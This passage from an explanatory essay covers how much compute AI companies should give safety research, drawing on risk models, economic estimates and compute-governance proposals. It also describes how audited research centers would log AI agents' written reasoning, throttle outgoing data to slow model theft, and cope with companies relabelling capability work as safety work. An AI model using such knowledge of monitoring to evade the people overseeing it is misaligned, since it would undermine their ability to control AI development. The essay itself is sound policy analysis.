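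In the spillover versions, a chip used for safety advances capability one-fifth as much as a chip used for capability research. Raising safety's share from 5% to 14.5% then speeds up capability research by about 2%, so completion comes about six days early and the risk rises from 58.0% to 58.7%. But customers also get better models and the freed chips sooner, so they lose less than expected. A regulator who had known about the spillover could have used that difference to give safety more compute, lowering the risk to about 53%.

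Spillover in this model is mostly a missed opportunity, whereas critics of RLHF treated it as a harm. The difference comes from what the model leaves out. It assumes that finishing early is good for customers, that the danger ends at completion, and that no rival copies the advance and speeds up. It also assumes that the regulator can see exactly which chips do safety work, even when that work has a side effect on capability. A company that relabelled its capability research as safety would be a separate problem.

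### How far to trust the numbers

The 75% is an assumption that Gan takes from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal for regulating AI development in the United States. The same example gives a 40% risk if companies had to show that their systems were safe. Gan treats the drop from 75% to 40% as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period and uses it to work out how productive safety research is. On that reading, safety research is quite productive. Gan also assumes the split between the two kinds of hazard.

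The choice of 75% affects the size of the risk but not where the compute should come from. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, the best policy that takes compute from customers lowers it to about 14%, and the threshold is still 63.5%, because every hazard shrinks by the same factor.

A more serious problem is the assumption that danger ends when AI surpasses the top experts, because an AI still under control at that point can help align its successors. If the danger instead continues at its final level and declines only as knowledge grows, a constant safety share of 14.5% leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe. The threshold hardly changes in this case either, but knowing where the compute should come from is not much use if the policy almost certainly fails.

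Gan, the paper's only author, used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft. Gan checked all the output and takes responsibility for it. The 4.1-month delay, the 14.8% share and the 57.7% risk are easy to confirm because they follow from the published formulas. The best multi-stage policies Gan reports are harder to verify because they come from a computer search, and Gan doesn't claim they are the best possible.

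The model also has only one company, which obeys the regulator and has no aims of its own. In practice, someone would have to check how a company used its chips. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that covers internal controls and outside auditors. But as Gan points out, the accord doesn't set an amount of compute for safety.

### Should safety get a third?

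In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) call on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, an amount comparable to their spending on capability. This is much more than companies now spend. *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

Their reason is that many safety problems won't go away as models get larger, and comparatively little work has been done on them. They cite estimates that only 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety. The problems they list include supervising systems that can produce false but convincing answers, and testing for dangerous abilities. They also include reducing bias and defending against misuse, which makes their list broader than what Gan counts as safety. The one-third figure is best read as a judgment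 that safety and capability deserve similar effort, since they don't calculate it from a model of costs and benefits.

Gan's formulas show what such a rule might cost if it applied to compute. At full speed, safety has 5 of the 55 percentage points that go to research, or 9%. A company could raise this to a third in two ways:

| | Customers pay | Capability research pays |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 50% | 36.7% |
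| Safety research | 25% | 18.3% |
| Customers | 25% | 45% |
| Delay to completion | none | 1.8 months |
| Chance of catastrophe | 46% | 47% |
| Services lost, if customers can use the freed chips | 25% | 33% |
| Services lost, if they can't | 25% | 18% |

The two versions are almost equally safe. Safety gets far fewer chips when the compute comes from capability research, but slower capability progress gives safety researchers more time. Both versions cost more than the 11.5% limit in the main case. A rule that specifies only safety's share of research leaves a large decision to the company, which can meet the target by cutting either services or capability research.

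The best two-stage policy also gives safety about a third of research compute, but only until month 12, when safety's share drops back to 9%. A regulator that required a third throughout would direct a lot of compute to safety work in the final months, when that work has less danger left to prevent.

### How much is AI safety worth?

Economists have also asked how much society should spend on safety in the first place. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value US agencies place on preventing a death, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of dying is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average American produces in a year. If g is the share of income to spend on reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies:

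g / (1 − g) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a value of life of 180, the product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%, so society should spend nearly 2% of its income on AI safety.

Jones' full model gives a much larger number. It assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, that spending could eliminate at most half of this risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of that avoidable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation counts only people alive today. Giving some weight to one future generation raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP.

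The result is large mainly because of the assumption that spending works fairly well. In the main case, multiplying the yearly effectiveness of spending (0.5) by the ten years available and by what people would pay to avoid the removable risk (0.6 of a year's GDP) gives 3. Spending is worthwhile only if this product is above 1, so if each dollar did a fifth as much good, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero.

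Jones accounts for this uncertainty by running the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The average answer is 8.1% of GDP. About a third of the runs give zero, while 65% give at least 1%.

Even 1% would be about $850 per American per year, or $290 billion in total. That is nearly 6,000 times Nvidia's yearly pledge to UK researchers. Safety researchers probably couldn't spend that much well at short notice, but the money would also cover other measures that reduce the risk, such as security or slower deployment.

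*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. It finds that even at the lowest risk estimates from AI experts, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to eliminate the risk completely. This doesn't mean that a safety programme of that size would succeed or be the best use of the money.

These estimates support spending far more on safety than anyone does now, but they don't imply that the money should buy chips. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and use the revenue for safety research. Such a tax would raise costs for both customers and capability research, so no one would have to choose between Gan's two sources. However, it would apply to both regardless of which is cheaper.

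### What happens when companies compete

A company that takes compute for safety from capability research may lose ground to rivals, so taking it from customers could be easier even when it is more expensive. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models several companies that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a company's chance of building AGI first but leaves less to make it safe.

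If the same total resources are divided among more companies, they put a larger share into speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster when it does. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also define a critical number of companies, above which reaching AGI changes from an expected gain for each company to an expected loss, but the companies keep racing anyway.

In this model, giving every company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on which side of the critical number the industry is on. Jensen and colleagues also found that cheaper compute could raise or lower the risk, but in their model the direction depended on how fast safety gets harder.

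Gan's answer about where safety compute should come from applies most directly to a rule that covers every leading company, because if a rule bound only one, its rivals could continue their research while it slowed down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan's companion paper, tries to measure how much of the rush comes from companies ignoring the danger they create for others and how much from wanting to win. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor could each help in some circumstances.

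## Can control over compute be used to favour safety work?

A rule that makes every leading company use some of its chips for safety research works only if somebody can find the chips and check how the companies use them. Finding and counting chips is fairly easy, but checking their use is much harder because a safety experiment and a capability experiment can involve almost the same computation.

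### Why compute is easier to control than data or algorithms

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) identifies four properties that make compute practical to regulate. Large amounts of it are detectable, because frontier models need thousands of chips in buildings that draw enormous amounts of power. The paper cites an estimate that only around 140 data centers had more than about 100 megawatts of capacity in 2023. Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

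Third, compute is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, but has no comparable way to measure a researcher's talent. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. TSMC and ASML are two of its bottlenecks, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-center chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

They distinguish three things that governments could do with this control:

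- Visibility is knowing who has compute and roughly how they use it. Cloud companies could have to identify their largest customers, or chip companies could have to register every sale of an AI chip.
- Allocation is directing compute to chosen projects, as NAIRR does for American researchers.
- Enforcement is stopping people who break a rule, for instance by limiting how many chips they can connect or by requiring several parties to approve a large training run.

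Favouring safety work mostly means allocating compute to it, but this also requires visibility, because someone has to check where the chips went. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these measures would be desirable, and they present them as ideas that need more study.

### Discounts for passing a safety audit

*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* favours discounts for developers that pass a safety audit over unconditional subsidies, but only as a direction for further work.

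One detail matters a lot. Suppose a company with a fixed budget buys 100 chips and uses 5 of them for safety. With a 10% discount, it can buy 111. If the audit requires 10% of its chips to go to safety, the company ends up with 11 for safety and 100 for everything else, up from 95. The discount has paid for extra capability research as well as extra safety research. To prevent that, the audit has to require at least this share for safety:

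required share = 1 − (1 − old share) × (1 − discount)

In the example, the required share is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 = 14.5%. With a 30% discount, it would be 33.5%. At these levels the company gains nothing for its other work, so a regulator would have to ask for slightly less if it wanted companies to join voluntarily.

An audit could instead test the finished model, so nobody would have to decide which of the company's chips were used for safety work. But Ren and colleagues found that around half of safety benchmarks are closely correlated with capability, so if the tests were badly chosen, a company could earn the discount by building a more capable model. A cloud discount would also have little effect on a developer like Google that owns its data centers.

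### The Institute for Progress proposal

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "pacing" automated AI research, or controlling its speed. As one way to do this, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) consult companies and outside experts to develop guidelines that include thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. A company that crossed a threshold would get incentives to move chips and staff to other work.

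Compute could be redirected to wider use of AI, such as serving more customers and building new applications, or to research that would make further automation safer. This research could improve the models or strengthen society's defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. IFP doesn't think today's automation justifies redirecting compute, but it wants guidelines ready in case progress suddenly accelerates. It expects that even if the industry's pace were limited, AI might improve much faster than it does now.

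IFP also wants CAISI to place staff inside the companies and to be able to subsidise compute for their alignment teams. It recommends a CAISI budget of at least $84 million a year, and says that managing a real reallocation would probably take much more. At $3.39 per chip-hour, the whole $84 million would keep about 2,800 H100s running all year, less than a tenth of what Anthropic's safety research seems to have used in July 2026. Pressure on companies to move large numbers of chips to safety work would have to come from something other than CAISI's budget.

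It is easier to verify that a company has moved chips to serving customers than to safety research. Serving customers involves inference, which looks different from training, and customers can confirm that they received the service. Safety research has no such outward sign. A company that had to prove it had moved its chips might therefore choose to serve more customers, even if safety researchers needed the chips more.

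So far, companies have no such obligation, since the White House accord of September 2026 sets no share of compute for safety.

### Plan A's open research centers

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a future in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group calls this future Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an unofficial summary by someone who wrote small parts of the plan, the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones, and move them all to data centers that both sides can audit.

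The group's *AI 2040 transparency plan* separates these data centers into two types. Inference centers run only approved models. Research centers allow experiments and training, and they also host any AI agents that work on AI research. This separation would stop a company from running automated capability research in an inference center and reporting it as customer service.

Under the plan, the companies' code, prompts and their agents' written reasoning inside the research centers all go into a record. Anyone can request information from it, and whatever leaves the building also goes into a public database. Model parameters and activations stay in a separate store that no person can view directly. Outgoing data is limited to about one megabyte per second to make stealing a model slow. Members of the public can buy compute in the centers and run experiments on the newest models, including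 versions still in training.

Outside safety researchers would no longer need a developer's permission to study its frontier models, but they would have to do their analysis inside. Google's Gemma Scope team saved about 115 terabytes of activations from one place in one layer. Sending that much out at one megabyte per second would take more than three and a half years, even if the rules allowed it and nobody else needed the connection.

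The plan's designers expect the public record to make it possible to verify agreements about "safety taxes", the performance that developers give up for safety. One such agreement could set a minimum share of compute for safety research. If the companies in a research center had 500,000 chips and had agreed to use 10% of them this way, the record would have to contain 50,000 chips' worth of work that outsiders accept as safety research. A company that passed off capability work as safety work couldn't predict who would examine the record or how. It would also have less reason to try, because its rivals could immediately use whatever it discovered.

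That is the best answer so far to the problem of relabelled work, but it would let more research leak. The designers' very rough guess is that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under this plan, compared with 14% if researchers had to stay inside sealed data centers. Safety findings that also improve capability, as RLHF did, would leak too, and a secret project could use them. The designers accept this because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects.

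The companies would also lose some of their most valuable property, and the United States would give up much of its lead. Semafor compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders put aside politics and greed. The practical question for the next few years is how much a regulator could learn with less access.

### One training job seen by three observers

Suppose a company rents chips for five days to repeat one of O'Brien and colleagues' data-filtering runs. Before training starts, a program removes every document that contains certain terms. If the terms come from research on biological weapons, this is a safety experiment. But it would be capability research if another team ran the same program with a different list of terms, to test whether a model gets better at science when it never reads pages from unreliable health websites.

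The cloud provider knows who the customer is and bills for 15,632 chip-hours. At the H100's theoretical top speed, that is 1.1×10²³ FLOP, so the provider can be sure that the customer has not trained a model as large as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3×10²⁴. It can probably also tell that the job is training. As Sastry and colleagues explain, a cluster that serves customers constantly exchanges data with the internet, while a training cluster mostly reads data stored nearby. The provider cannot tell from any of this which list the company used.

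A monitor on the chip records much more detail, but the record is hard to interpret because the chip receives a long sequence of simple instructions to multiply or move numbers. With cryptographic hardware, the chip could keep a log that the company can't easily forge, which inspectors could later use to check the company's account of the job. A technique called proof-of-learning could help show how much compute went into a particular model. These methods need more research, but they might catch a company that declared a five-day experiment and ran one ten times as large. They would not distinguish the two versions of this experiment, because a chip does the same arithmetic on a page about viruses as on a page about diets.

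An evaluator who works inside the company could read the list, ask the team what the experiment was for, look at the documents it removed, and find out later who used the results. Some cases would still be unclear. A safety team might find that removing 8% of the documents hardly affects the model's general knowledge, and colleagues might then use the same method to train the next product on less text. The experiment would have been run for safety, but it would also have made the company's next product cheaper to train.

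Evaluators today have far less freedom than this. A METR employee, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes a months-long study at four leading companies of the risk that people lose control of AI. METR had to show in advance how each question related to that risk, so it couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies decided what METR had to keep secret. A friend of the writer compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door.

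METR's first test of a company's defences from the inside involved one employee for three weeks, and he couldn't tell even his manager how it was going. The writer wants to do more of this embedded work. But a few evaluators could examine only a sample of a large company's experiments, so they would need some other way to choose which ones.

### What companies could measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measurements of how far AI companies have automated their research and what effects this has. One is how a company divides its compute among evaluation, experiments, several stages of training, AI agents used by its own staff, and customers. One program would label each job submitted to the cluster, and another would label the records of what agents and chatbots did. Companies already track their compute closely to control costs, so they would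 mainly have to add the labelling.

These categories describe activities rather than purposes, so the filtering run above would count as training or as an experiment, whichever list the company used. Chan and colleagues suggest other ways for a company to compare safety and capability research: counting the researchers on each team, asking both groups how much AI speeds up their work, and testing AI systems on both kinds of research task. Each measure has flaws, and they recommend using several together.

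A regulator could ask for an extra label that marks safety work, but small errors would matter a great deal because safety is such a small part of the total. Suppose 6% of a company's research compute really goes to safety. The labelling program recognises 90% of that and wrongly labels 5% of everything else as safety. The reported share is then:

0.06 × 0.9 + 0.94 × 0.05 = 10.1%

Almost half of the compute in that figure is unrelated to safety, although nobody has cheated. If the law required 10%, the company would already comply.

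Companies also have reasons to keep these numbers private, because competitors could learn from them how much compute a company has and how it uses it. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with only industry-wide totals. Totals would show whether safety is keeping up across the industry, but they can't be used to enforce a minimum share for each company. If one company gives safety 12% of its compute and another with the same amount of compute gives it 2%, the combined figure is 7%, which hides the second company's low share. IFP would like each company to publish its own breakdown, though it doesn't want the law to require this.

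Even a detailed report may be wrong. Chan and colleagues warn that outsiders could struggle to verify data that companies collect themselves, and suggest that companies hire independent organisations to collect some of it.

### Who decides what counts as safety?

An office that hands out chips for safety research has to decide which research qualifies, so it has power over ideas as well as companies. It could favour well-connected firms or refuse chips to researchers whose results embarrass the government. Sastry and colleagues list concentration of power and threats to privacy among the risks of controlling compute. They add that a regulator with records of every company's compute would be an attractive target for spies.

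Their safeguards include exempting small users, reviewing the controls regularly and giving people procedural protections. The exemption would also protect a lot of safety research, since the typical academic has about four chips. IFP likewise wants to avoid any new regulatory body that a few companies could capture.

Plan A relies on spreading power among several companies in several countries. They would reach similar levels of capability, and everyone could see their research. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a further protection. Each side would hold kill switches for the chips its rival had added since the agreement, and could destroy those chips if the agreement collapsed. That could deter one government from cheating the other, but it wouldn't help a company or country that both governments had agreed to shut out.

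### Hidden chips and relabelled work

Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The missing 1.5% would be about 300,000 of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that the world had in March 2026. If they were all in one place, they could complete the earlier 100-billion-parameter training run in under three hours. The group calculates that a country with this much hidden compute would still need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion.

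Better algorithms could shorten that time. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expects researchers to publish an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, at which point control over large data centers would no longer help. Another replies with their own estimate that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of compute, so a small laboratory is unlikely to make such a discovery. Plan A also tries to slow algorithmic progress directly, but without the first commenter's preferred method of stopping researchers from talking to each other.

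A company required to spend a minimum share of its compute on safety research can evade the rule by labelling some of its capability research as safety research. It doesn't need to hide any chips, and a cloud provider or chip monitor wouldn't detect the change.

A government could give compute to university researchers, who have less to gain from passing off capabilities work as safety work because they don't sell frontier models. It would then have less reason to inspect every job, though it can't give them access to closed models.

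Another way is to check who controls the chips instead of what they compute. A provider's billing records already show how many chip-hours each account has used. If OpenAI had put the compute it promised in 2023 into an account that only the Superalignment team could use, and an auditor had published the hours every quarter, people could have found out whether the team got its 20% without relying on anonymous sources. The company could still fill such a team with capability researchers, but colleagues who had joined to work on safety would notice and might complain publicly, as Leike did in 2024.
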